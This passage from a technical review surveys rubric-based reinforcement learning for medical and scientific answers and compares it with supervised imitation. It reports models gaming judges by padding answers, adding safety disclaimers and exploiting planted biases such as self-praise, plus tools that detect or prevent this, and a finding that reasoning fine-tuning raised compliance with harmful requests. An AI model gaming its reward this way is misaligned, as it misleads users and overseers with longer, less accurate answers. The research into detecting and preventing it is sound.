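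### When a better rubric score means a worse answer

For the second comparison, the three panel models compared the model before training with the final model from the medical run that used the strong judge. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't (82% in the paper's counts that exclude ties). They also rated the responses from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

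| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

However, the instructions for grading without the rubric weren't neutral. They listed conciseness as one of five qualities and told the judges to pay special attention to false claims and to rank a short, accurate response above a long list with several errors. This probably helped the untrained model, whose responses were about a third as long as the trained model's. On HealthBench conversations, the preference for the untrained model was much weaker, and the overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. Having physicians compare even a few hundred pairs would have been more convincing.

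The content of the rubrics may explain why the answers got longer. Mahmoud and colleagues used a model to classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewards including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Only 8.6% rewards being correct or leaving something out. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the trained model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and omission criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest increase was for safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any answer. The share of those criteria met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%.

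The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Responses that met more of the criteria for including information also tended to contain more wrong claims, but the proportion of claims that were wrong hardly changed. The model seems to have made more errors mainly because it said more. The rubric's weights are a plausible cause, but the analysis only shows that these changes occurred together, because no model was trained on a rubric with different weights.

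### Using a stronger judge

Training with the strong judge improved the model's scores from the panel and on HealthBench. When one of the panel models graded overall quality without the rubric, quality still fell, but the strong judge roughly halved the fall in medicine and reduced it from 1.65 points to 0.31 in science. Training the medical model required grading about a million responses (12,519 prompts, 16 responses each, five passes), so the cost of the judge matters a good deal. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o mini.

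A newer judge isn't necessarily strict enough. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench, using GPT-4o mini as the judge in one run and the more recent GPT-5.4-mini in another. In both runs, the training reward rose while scores from a panel of three stronger models fell. No judge can reliably spot an invented X-ray unless the developer gives it the patient's record.

### Giving credit only for what the response contains

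In one of Fan and Yoon's examples, a patient with a stent asks how often to have check-ups and whether that depends on the region. One criterion requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response says only that guidelines vary by region, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

They tested how common this is on 1,000 responses that had earned credit. GPT-5.5 deleted everything the criterion required and left the general statements. Two judges, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.4-mini, still credited the criterion in 82.0% and 69.8% of cases, respectively. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted general statements and kept the required content, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%. Deleting the required content rather than general statements therefore lowered the rates by only 11.1 and 25.2 percentage points. Some of the original credits may have been undeserved, and GPT-5.5 may have missed some of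 the required content when deleting it.

Fan and Yoon's remedy asks the judge for three scores between 0 and 1 on each criterion. *Satisfaction* measures whether the response fulfils the requirement, *coverage* whether it contains the required information or action, and *support* whether the available evidence backs it up. The credit is the lowest of the three:

$$\rho_k = \min\left(u_k^{\text{sat}},\; u_k^{\text{cov}},\; u_k^{\text{sup}}\right)$$

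In the stent example, a satisfaction score of 1 no longer helps if coverage is 0. The total rubric reward is also capped at a score for how well the evidence supports the whole response. If the judge gives letter B a support score of 0.5 because of the X-ray, the letter's rubric reward is at most 0.5, even if no criterion covers invented findings. The cap can therefore make up for some missing criteria as well as some judge errors.

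When Fan and Yoon removed these checks from their full method, accuracy on the hardest HealthBench conversations fell by 1.22 points, a modest difference from a single run. The same judge also provides all three scores, so more specific questions help only if the judge answers them more accurately.

### Testing the judge before training

A developer may be able to find out before training how a judge will go wrong. Arunkumar and colleagues tried this in their access-control study, where one judge's score reached 0.940 while true quality fell. They gave each judge pairs of explanations of known quality and measured its *selection error*, which is how often it prefers the worse one, with ties counting as half. For example, a judge that prefers the worse explanation in 15 of 100 pairs and scores both equally in another 10 has a selection error of 0.20.

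They also recorded whether each judge's scores were too high or too low on average. The table shows five of the imperfect judges and the results of training on each. True quality started at 0.731 in every run.

| What the judge did | Selection error | What happened | Final true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored correctly | 0 | The model improved | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checked that the cited reasons were sufficient | 0.208 | Padding | 0.667, 0.639 |
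| Rewarded relevant reasons, ignored irrelevant ones | 0.132 | Padding | 0.692 |
| Misread 15% of the features at random | 0.143 | Weaker learning signal | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Checked only the decision | 0.504 | Learning nearly stopped | 0.714 |
| Confused similar features | 0.030 | Little or no harm | 0.844, 0.806 |

Selection error alone doesn't predict the type of failure. The judge that ignored irrelevant reasons and the one that misread features at random had almost the same selection error. The first was too generous, so the model could raise its score by padding, while the second scored too low and gave the model no such shortcut to learn. The judge that checked only the decision gave every response in a group the same score in 137 of 150 steps. Predicting these ties also requires a short trial run, so it can't be done entirely before training.

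The same four types of outcome recurred when the researchers repeated the experiments with different software and models, but the amount of damage differed. For the judge that checked sufficiency, the final loss relative to training on the exact reward was 0.218 in the first set of runs and between 0.017 and 0.096 in ten later runs. The researchers fitted their formula for the amount of damage after the first runs, so only the later runs tested its predictions.

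One of the judges was a language model from the Claude Haiku family. It had a selection error of 0.090 and tended to score slightly too low. The model trained on its scores reached 0.865, about the same as with the exact reward. This is encouraging for automated judges, but it was a single run on a task where the judge only had to identify which features an explanation cited.

All the trained models had about four billion parameters, and access rules are far simpler than medical letters. To check a judge of letters, clinicians would have to rank pairs of letters by quality. Testing the judge on a hundred well-chosen pairs, including some letters with padding or invented findings, would take much less work than discovering its weakness after training.

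An ordinary evaluation may miss this padding. When Arunkumar and colleagues tested the padding model on real access policies, it had the highest F1 of all their models because it cited nearly every feature and so seldom missed a relevant one. But its precision, the share of cited features that were relevant, tied for the lowest.

### Planting a known bias

Researchers can also study judges by giving one a deliberate weakness. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test environment called CHERRL, in which a second judge adds 0.5 to the score of any response with a chosen feature. For instance, if the feature is self-praise, a response that the ordinary judge scores 0.6 gets 1.1 when it contains self-praise. The researchers record the ordinary score and the bonus separately, so they can see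 when the model starts to get the bonus while doing worse on the task.

Researchers planted four biases, one at a time, in training on HealthBench and on a set of instruction-following tasks. The biases favoured certain words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and self-praise. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight settings, but at very different times. On HealthBench, it began exploiting the bias towards blessings around step 68 and the bias towards self-praise around step 460.

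The model learned to exploit a bias sooner when good answers already tended to have the rewarded feature early in training. Ordinary learning makes such a feature more common, and the bonus then reinforces it further. If this holds generally, the first biases to appear will favour features that resemble good work, such as thoroughness or a caring tone, which are also the hardest to recognise as faults.

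Self-praise did the most damage, lowering the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 before training to 36.1. Training without a planted bias raised the score to 47.4.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches the training records for the start of the exploitation without seeing the two parts of the score. It detected all six cases, and its best version's estimate of the starting point was off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that examined one step at a time missed three. The agent doesn't correct the reward, though, and the tests mainly used one four-billion-parameter model with one planted bias per run. Real judges have several biases, and the judge that supplied the "clean" score probably does too.

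### Adding criteria for what to avoid

Rubrics that mostly reward a response for what it includes seem to need more penalties. A rubric for the letter could deduct points for invented findings, irrelevant history and unsupported certainty. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding such criteria but did not test them. Gunjal and colleagues found that pitfall criteria written by a model made no difference to the score.

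The access-control experiments come closest to a controlled test. They compared an exact reward, which deducted points for irrelevant reasons, with a judge that ignored those reasons but otherwise worked in much the same way. Training on the exact reward raised true quality from 0.731 to an average of 0.871, while training without the deduction lowered it to 0.692. A penalty for unnecessary material can therefore matter a great deal when the judge applies it correctly. But the exact reward came from a program that could identify which reasons were irrelevant. The judge of a medical letter has to decide whether a line about the patient's earlier illnesses is padding or useful background.

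Experts also cannot list every way an answer can be misleading, vague or slightly wrong, whereas the facts it should contain are usually few. Clinicians could write one general penalty for false statements, but the judge would then have to check every claim in the answer, which is harder than looking for a particular fact.

### Attacking the rubric before training

Developers can have a model look for faults in a rubric instead of trying to imagine them all themselves. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, RubricArmor, that does this before training starts. One model writes a response designed to get full marks under the rubric despite a serious defect. The judge scores it, and another model confirms that the defect is real and serious. A repair model then changes the rubric so that the response loses marks. A reviewing model accepts the change only if the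 rubric still contains its other valid criteria. The cycle runs up to seven times.

For the chest-pain letter, the attacking model might schedule the second troponin test for next month. The letter would meet the criterion "arranges a second troponin test", but a test that late is useless for deciding whether the patient is having a heart attack now. The repaired criterion would set a time limit for the test.

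On pairs of responses with known preferences, RubricArmor's rubrics scored the better response higher in 77.1% of cases, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly and 74.0% for the best alternative. The rubrics grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on one set of tests, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than longer lists. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible defects instead of writing out a flawed response.

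They then trained three models on 2,000 general chat prompts, and RubricArmor came first in 13 of 15 comparisons. Its lead was more consistent when the evaluation corrected for length and formatting, which is indirect evidence that the models relied less on padding. The study did not track undeserved credit during training or use professional tasks. Language models also fill every role, so a defect that only a cardiologist would recognise may remain after all seven rounds.

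### Updating the rubric during training

A rubric that works at the start of training may fail once the model learns to exploit a loosely worded criterion. Fan and Yoon therefore revise their rubric between stages of training, using the model's latest responses. For example, if responses earn credit for "considers the patient's location" without asking where the patient is, a model may reword the criterion as "asks for the patient's location". The revision takes effect only if it makes the judge agree more closely with a reference panel on held-out responses, and if a separate review finds that the underlying requirement hasn't changed. These checks keep the rubric from drifting towards whatever the model already does.

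The method also gives more weight to groups of criteria that the model often fails, but limits the increase so that an optional criterion cannot outweigh an essential one. During training, 45.2% of the HealthBench criteria changed at least once.

Most of the gain in the main results came from changing the training algorithm. On PubMedQA, whose questions have known answers, the full method scored 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points higher than ordinary GRPO with a fixed judge, but only 0.2 to 1.8 points higher than the best of three other GRPO variants. Each result comes from one run.

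Updating the rubric during training does seem to help. For a four-billion-parameter model, keeping the rubric's wording and weights fixed lowered accuracy on the hardest HealthBench conversations by 3.17 points, more than twice the effect of removing the evidence checks. Restarting training with the finished rubric gave only 9.0%, compared with 13.0% for the full method and 10.6% for ordinary GRPO with the original rubric. The revisions may have helped because they addressed the errors the model was making at the time.

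### Leaving out criteria at random

An approach that takes fewer resources is to vary which criteria count during training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang and colleagues randomly remove about 30% or 50% of a rubric's criteria at each training step, always keeping at least three. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison within the group stays fair. A trick that satisfies one criterion then raises the score only some of the time, while a response that is better in many ways still scores higher.

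The effect was clearest late in training. For an eight-billion-parameter model, removing 50% of the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% on the hardest HealthBench conversations, and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions. Removing 60% slightly lowered the medical score.

The method slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The training judge still gave undeserved credit for 37.2% of the medical criteria, down from 40.4%. The best medical score at any point in training was 31.5% with dropout and 31.2% without, so a developer who could stop training at the peak would gain almost nothing from dropout.

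Random removal can also drop an important penalty. The letter's rubric has four criteria and must keep at least three, so each would be missing from a quarter of the steps. Whenever the penalty for invented findings is missing, letter B scores higher than letter A. A developer could exempt such penalties from removal, though Yang and colleagues did not test this.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria test much the same thing, removing each independently with 50% probability drops all three only one time in eight. Removing them together raises this to about half the time, and it improved the stronger judge's scores in both subjects. A method that gave more weight to the criteria on which responses differed most scored 27.0% in medicine, below ordinary training. Changing weights during training can therefore do harm, so the limits Fan and Yoon placed on their changes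 seem prudent.

### Knowing when to stop

Stopping at the peak requires a measure of quality that the training judge hasn't distorted. Mahmoud and colleagues propose one that uses only the model's own probabilities. They put the rubric C in the prompt, have the model write responses y, and compare how likely those responses are with and without the rubric. With |y| for the number of tokens, the measure is the average of

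$$\Delta = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, C)}{|y|}$$

Suppose a response has an average log-probability per token of −0.5 with the rubric in the prompt and −0.8 without it, a difference of −0.3. As the model learns to write such responses without the rubric, the difference moves towards zero. If it widens again, the model is moving away from what it would write if prompted to follow the rubric.

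This works because the model follows a rubric much better when the rubric is in its prompt. In medicine, the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 with the criteria, while the model trained on the weak judge never scored above 0.38 without them. Responses written with the rubric are therefore a fairly stable target.

In all four runs, the measure closely followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The weak judge's score kept rising almost to the end, so it didn't show when to stop. In the medical runs with the weak judge and three sizes of model, stopping at the measure's peak gave a panel score at most 0.13% below the best. Following the training judge's score gave one 0.45% to 1.81% below the best, so using the measure helped slightly.

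The measure can't detect a criterion missing from the rubric, because it compares the model only with responses written to satisfy that rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the measure kept improving until the end of training. A developer relying on it would have kept training, even though the panel preferred the untrained model's answers when it graded without the rubric.

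## What imitation and reward optimisation each teach a model

A model learns from experts' texts in imitation, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and from its own scored attempts in reward optimisation. Imitation involves no scoring for the model to exploit, so developers worried about reward hacking have a reason to prefer it, unless it has serious failings of its own.

### The argument against imitation alone

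The usual argument for adding a reward has five premises: an expert's text is only one of many good answers, the SFT loss does not reflect the consequences of a mistake, imitation gives a model no practice at recovering from its own mistakes, judging an answer is easier than writing one, and the available reward is accurate enough to use.

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin et al., 2026) illustrates the first premise with a simple sum. "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" are all correct replies to 2 + 2, but a teacher may always write the same one, and SFT trains the model to share that habit. This matters less when the training texts vary. If half of a hospital's letters use "discharged" and half use "sent home", the SFT loss is lowest when the model gives each phrase a probability of 50%. A hospital may also want the model to learn a house style.

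The standard loss for imitating expert text doesn't weight words by their consequences. Suppose a letter contains a drug dose and 20 words that are a matter of taste. Raising the probability of the correct dose from 0.90 to 0.99 lowers the loss by 0.10. Raising the probability of each of the 20 words from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers it by 3.6, although the patient gains nothing. A model that could learn everything perfectly would get the dose right too, but a real model has limited capacity and training time, so it may learn the wording at the expense of the dose. A developer can give doses extra weight in the loss. A reward based on a rubric also needs deliberate design, because it penalises a wrong dose heavily only if somebody wrote a criterion that does so.

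Recovering from mistakes matters most in long tasks. Suppose a model has learned from flawless consultations and has a 2% chance of making a mistake in each turn. If every turn after a mistake also goes wrong, because no training example contained a mistake, an average of 3.7 turns go wrong in a consultation of 20. If the model recovers immediately each time, the average is 0.4. Training on the model's own attempts gives it practice in the situations that its mistakes create.

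But this practice doesn't require a reward. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) cites a well-known 2011 result in which learning on-policy worked better than learning from a fixed dataset, even though the same expert provided the supervision for both. For example, a cardiologist could correct the model's drafts, and the model could imitate her corrections. Expert demonstrations can also include mistakes and their corrections, although finished letters rarely do.

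The first three premises therefore support varied demonstrations, weighted losses and on-policy practice, but the case for a reward depends on the other two.

### Whether judging is easier than writing

An early experiment suggested that people could recognise better summaries than they had written. *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used RLHF to train language models to summarise Reddit posts. Evaluators preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the human-written references 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model about ten times larger, trained only to imitate the references, 43% of the time. Longer summaries had an advantage, but after a correction for length, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on feedback still beat the references about 65% of the time.

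The posters wrote the reference summaries themselves, so the result shows that a model can beat casual writing, but not that it can beat a careful professional. It also shows that reference texts can limit imitation when the available judges have higher standards than the writers. Physicians' answers on HealthBench raise a similar possibility.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) offer a theoretical explanation in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They start from the puzzle that training through a reward model can only lose information compared with training the policy directly on the preferences, because the policy's own samples contain no new information about what people want.

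A model that judges text well may be much simpler than one that writes it well. Suppose the quality of a letter depends on ten yes-or-no properties. A reward model needs to learn ten weights, and a modest number of comparisons may be enough for that, while a policy has to learn to produce hundreds of suitable tokens for every patient. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are best for some simple reward model, which rules out most of the policies that direct training would have to consider. The computation spent on this search replaces some of the data.

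The theory predicts no such benefit when judging is as hard as writing. In one test, Swamy and colleagues asked for two-word summaries, which are about as easy to write as to judge, and the advantage of learning from the model's own samples disappeared. But they were comparing two ways of learning from preferences, so their experiments don't measure the benefit of a reward over imitating expert text.

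Some parts of professional work are quick to check and others are slow. A cardiologist can see at a glance that a letter includes no plan for a second troponin test. But to check whether the patient had the X-ray it mentions, she has to search the record, which may take longer than writing the sentence correctly would have.

The weakest premise is generally that the reward is accurate, because its accuracy depends on the judge and on how far training goes. An inaccurate reward can still be worth using if the developer stops training before the reward's errors outweigh its benefits.

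### Two schools of clinicians

The two methods also respond differently when experts disagree. Let p be the distribution of plans that the model should learn. The average SFT loss equals a constant plus the *forward KL divergence*:

$$KL(p \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

Imitation minimises the *forward KL divergence*, KL(p‖π), where p is the distribution of expert text and π is the model. This divergence becomes very large if the model gives little probability to something that experts often write, so the model learns to cover everything in the expert text, including the padding. Reward optimisation with a KL penalty minimises the *reverse KL divergence*, KL(π‖p), where p is now the reference policy reweighted by reward. Lambert points out that the samples here come from the model's own policy. The reverse divergence penalises the model heavily for writing text that the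 target makes unlikely, but much less for never writing some of the text that the target makes likely.

Suppose one school of clinicians keeps patients like the woman with chest pain in hospital overnight, and another sends them home with a clinic appointment in two days. Both plans are sensible, but a letter that muddles them sends her home and leaves the follow-up to a ward team that will never see her. To compare the two divergences, assume that the reward and the experts' letters lead to the same target, and that the model can't match this target exactly but can learn one of two other policies.

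| Policy | Overnight stay | Home with appointment | Muddled plan | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Spread out | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| Concentrated | 97% | 1% | 2% | 1.57 | 0.62 |

Forward KL favours the policy that covers both schools, even though it writes a muddled plan 40% of the time. Reverse KL favours the policy that seldom writes a muddled plan but almost always follows the same school. The second policy is clearly better for a single patient, but a poor choice for a teaching tool that should show students the range of accepted practice.

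The contrast is weaker if the model can match the target, because both divergences are then zero. Training on a reward also doesn't have to make a model favour one correct answer over another. Liang and colleagues prove, for a very simple model, that if equally correct answers start with equal probabilities and earn the same reward, exact training keeps their probabilities equal. But a rubric written by members of one school may score the other school's plan slightly lower. If the two plans start equally likely and score 0.9 and 0.8, training with a KL penalty of β = 0.02 gives the higher-scoring plan 99.3% of the probability. The developer might mistake this for a medical consensus, when it comes from the rubric and the small penalty.

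### "SFT memorises, RL generalises"

A model that has learned a job should still be able to do it when the rules change. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a card game and a navigation task, neither of which is professional work. In the card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The navigation task used compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule.

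The researchers gave an 11-billion-parameter Llama model some initial SFT, then trained it further with either SFT or PPO, using the same amount of computation for each. The table shows success rates under the new rules for the card game and the share of correct steps for navigation.

| Task | After initial SFT | After more SFT | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
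| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

SFT made the model worse in every case. The gains from PPO in the card game were small and depended on letting the model try again after feedback from the program that checked its answers. Performance under the new rules rose by 6.0 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.5 with one.

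The collapse after SFT would be a serious problem in a hospital. If a laboratory changed its troponin threshold and the prompt included the new value, a model that failed this way would keep using the old one.

#### Varying the instructions

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) traced much of the collapse to the training prompts. They used the same card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. When they replaced Sokoban's commands "up", "down", "left" and "right" with numbers, a Qwen model trained by SFT on answers alone solved no puzzles. When they kept the new instructions but scored its moves by the old command names, it succeeded 93% of the time. It could still solve the puzzles, but it was ignoring the instructions, which had been identical in every training example.

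They tried replacing the command names with random words in each training example, varying the card values, and adding written-out reasoning to the demonstrations. The table gives the Qwen model's success rates.

| Training | Sokoban, usual commands | Sokoban, numbered commands | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, new values of 11, 12 and 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98% | 0% | 19% | 6% |
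| SFT on answers, varied instructions | 91% | 89% | 9% | 7% |
| SFT on reasoning | 100% | 80% | 28% | 86% |
| SFT on reasoning, varied instructions | 100% | 98% | 40% | 89% |
| Brief SFT, then GRPO | 90% | 69% | 10% | 80% |

Varied instructions fixed the problem with renamed commands. Without the reasoning, though, they made almost no difference on the card rule that Chu and colleagues had tested. With both changes, SFT did better than GRPO on all four measures.

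The demonstrations with reasoning came from a model that Lin and colleagues had already trained on each task by reinforcement learning, so this result doesn't quite show that imitation works better than reinforcement learning. They also picked the best version of each model by its average score on these tests, so all the scores are somewhat higher than they would be on new tests.

#### Training for longer on better solutions

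Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, argue that some experiments stopped training too early. They trained Qwen3-14B on 20,480 mathematics problems with long solutions from a larger model. After one pass through the data, the model had improved at mathematics, but its scores on some other tasks had hardly changed or had fallen. Over eight passes, many of those scores fell and then rose above their starting values. Repetition itself helped even when the number of training steps was the same, with eight passes through 2,500 problems giving a science score of 59.9%, compared with 46.8% for one pass through all 20,480.

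The kind of text mattered at least as much.

| Text used for SFT | Mathematics | Coding | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 37.5% | 44.1% |
| Model's solutions with full reasoning | 95.1% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| The same solutions without the reasoning | 82.4% | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| Reasoning about an arithmetic game | 91.5% | 43.8% | 53.0% |
| Human-written solutions | 74.8% | 20.4% | 38.4% |

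Training on human-written solutions made the model worse at all three. Those solutions were short, of mixed quality and sometimes missing steps, so this result is not evidence against human demonstrations in general. But many hospital notes have the same defects. The arithmetic game involves almost no science or coding knowledge, so the improvement from training on it suggests the model learned habits such as checking a result and going back after a false start. Imitation can therefore teach a model to recover from mistakes if the texts show this.

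Training on the reasoning also made the models comply with harmful requests much more often. In 67.3% of its responses to such requests, Qwen3-14B gave a justification for helping, such as an educational purpose, and complied, up from 6.3% before training. Training on the solutions alone raised the rate from 6.3% to 31.0%. Smaller models also gained less, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse.

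Ren and colleagues compared SFT with GRPO, using the same starting model, problems and number of updates for both. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, but they caution that they did not match the total computation and that GRPO is sensitive to the choice of reward.

#### Matching the amount of data

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that the usual comparison gives SFT less text than RL. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve tasks from other fields. GRPO generated eight solutions to each problem, while SFT used one correct solution. GRPO raised the average score on the twelve tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT matched GRPO on mathematics but did worse on the other tasks.

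Hou and colleagues then used SFT on about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as GRPO had produced, which closed most of the gap. Adding about 98,000 incorrect solutions, to match GRPO's total, closed the rest. This is surprising, since SFT trains the model to reproduce the errors too. They suggest that solutions with wrong answers still contain useful steps. This may not be true of letters with wrong doses.

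The best mixture, with 90% of its solutions from the GRPO-trained model and 10% from a stronger model, generalised better than GRPO. But a developer would have to do the reinforcement learning first to get most of that data. Answer format may also explain part of the original gap. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the model trained with SFT on the stronger model's solutions scored 1.1%. Guessing would score about 10%, so the testing program probably couldn't extract an answer from most of the responses.

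*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also attributes the gap to data, and filters the SFT examples to try to narrow it in models that handle images.

These replies show that SFT can generalise well in games and mathematics, but that it needs varied instructions, visible reasoning, many solutions per problem and enough training. A hospital archive is much like the data on which SFT did badly, because it offers one letter per visit, little of the reasoning behind it and, if a developer adds the same instruction to every example, a fixed prompt. In two of the three replies, the improved demonstrations came largely from models trained with rewards, so the practical choice is often how to use both methods.

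### What a model forgets

A model trained to write cardiology letters may get worse at answering questions about drugs. Shenfeld and colleagues measured such losses by training a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or using software tools, then testing it on six unrelated benchmarks. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. They tried dozens of settings for SFT and for GRPO, which used a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. When the models performed equally well on the new task, those trained with GRPO had lost less of their earlier ability than those trained with SFT.

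Imitation can change a model more than reward optimisation does, even when both lead it to write only acceptable text. Suppose a model writes an acceptable letter in style A 30% of the time, an acceptable one in style B 10% of the time, and an unacceptable one otherwise. It can satisfy a reward for acceptability by dropping the unacceptable letters and keeping the proportions of the rest, 75% to 25%. Its KL divergence from the original model is then 0.92. If it instead perfectly imitates an expert who always writes in style B, the divergence is 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the successful policy nearest to the original model.

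Another experiment tested whether GRPO causes less forgetting than SFT because it penalises wrong answers. Training the model to imitate its own correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. Training on fixed examples with a penalty for wrong answers caused about as much as SFT. So the reduction in forgetting came from training on the model's own text.

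SFT can even cause less forgetting than reinforcement learning if its examples are close enough to what the model would already write. Shenfeld and colleagues showed this in a toy task, in which a small network was given a handwritten digit and had to answer with any odd digit if it was odd, or any even digit if it was even. When they chose the correct labels that required the least change to the network's existing answers, SFT caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

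KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the toy task and 71% in the language models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker link, with a correlation of 0.52, or about 27% of the variation in a straight-line fit. It also found that GRPO caused less forgetting than SFT, and that SFT on text from a GRPO-trained model reduced forgetting. The evidence that on-policy text reduces forgetting is therefore stronger than the evidence that KL divergence fully explains why.

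Liang and colleagues show how copying a style can damage a model's knowledge even if every example is correct. In their mathematical model, each possible answer gets a score for its meaning plus a score for its style, and the answer with the highest total is chosen. Suppose "send home" is correct for an old task, with a meaning score of 1.0 and no style score, while "admit" has a meaning score of 0.6. If a new teacher strongly favours one way of writing "admit", SFT might add 0.7 for that wording. "Admit" would then score 1.3, and the model would admit a patient it used to send home. Training with a reward for correct meaning would not add this style score.

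They prove that, under stated conditions, SFT introduces errors on a task the model had already mastered, while reward training introduces none. But the errors are guaranteed only for a limited period of training, and with small enough steps they disappear if SFT continues indefinitely. This resembles the dip and recovery that Ren and colleagues saw, although the causes may differ. The analysis covers a linear model that outputs a single token, and the experiments are simulations of that model, so the results illustrate a mechanism but can't predict how much a clinical model would forget.

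### Methods that combine the two

Developers usually start with SFT because a reward can only reinforce responses that the model already produces. When Chu and colleagues skipped SFT, every reinforcement-learning run failed because the base model gave long, rambling responses that the checking program couldn't use. Lin and colleagues needed only ten steps of SFT before GRPO could work. Too much SFT is also a problem. When Chu and colleagues started from a heavily overtrained model, PPO could not restore its performance under new rules.

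*Rejection sampling* is a simple way to combine the methods. The model writes several letters, a judge discards the bad ones, and SFT trains the model on the rest. These letters are close to what the model already writes, which should limit forgetting, but the model also trains on any bad letters the judge misses.

*Distillation* trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In ordinary distillation the student learns from texts that the teacher wrote. In *on-policy distillation* the student writes the text, and the teacher supplies its own probability for each token. Training minimises

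$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right]$$

which is the reverse KL divergence between student and teacher. Suppose the student writes a dose of "50" with probability 0.4, and the teacher would have written it with probability 0.001. That token adds 6.0 to the sum. If the student writes "begin" with probability 0.4 and the teacher's figure is 0.3, it adds only 0.3. The student therefore gets a separate signal for every token, whereas GRPO gives the whole letter one score. It also gets guidance on what to write after its own mistakes.

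The teacher has to be a model, because a cardiologist can't state her probability for every word. *Self-distillation* can still use an expert's work. Liang and colleagues describe a 2026 version by Shenfeld and co-authors, in which the teacher is given an expert's demonstration and guides the student's own attempts without an explicit reward. This reduced forgetting while the model learned new skills. For the chest-pain letter, the teacher could be a copy of the student with the cardiologist's letter in its prompt.

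Such a teacher would pass on some of the letter's faults. If the cardiologist mentioned a laboratory result that isn't in the student's prompt, the teacher would give that result a high probability. The student could then learn to invent results, as a model can when it trains on clinicians' unsupported edits. A developer would have to remove such facts from the letter or add their source to the student's prompt.

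## Direct comparisons on expert tasks

Few studies have compared imitation with reward optimisation on professional work, and fewer still have asked professionals to judge the results. In most of these comparisons, researchers fine-tune a model on expert texts (SFT), then train the same model further with DPO or GRPO. They therefore compare SFT alone with SFT followed by DPO or GRPO, and the second model has had more training.

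### What a fair comparison needs

In a direct comparison of reward training and imitation, both models should start from the same point and learn from the same cases, with the same amount of computation. If reward training follows SFT, it should be compared with extra SFT on those same cases. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* comes close to this. Its SFT run used the same data, optimiser and settings as its DPO run, although only DPO could learn from the rejected answers.

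Each method also needs more than one run, because a single bad SFT run can make any alternative look good. Vosoughi and colleagues trained supervised versions of their X-ray checklist model alongside the reward-trained one. One supervised version marked all 12 findings as present on every X-ray. They trained each version only once, so they don't treat the results as a proper comparison.

Comparisons should use a measure of success that neither method used in training. Word overlap with the reference texts favours imitation, since SFT makes the reference wording more likely, and the training rubric favours the model trained on it. In *LexReward*, Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026) built separate reward models for the style of a legal answer, its legal elements (such as facts and statutes) and its chain of reasoning. Training on each one improved the quality it scores, which suggests that the training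 worked but doesn't show whether a lawyer would prefer the answers. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), a study of tutoring, avoids this problem by basing its claims about teaching on outside tests and on a scoring model that wasn't used in training.

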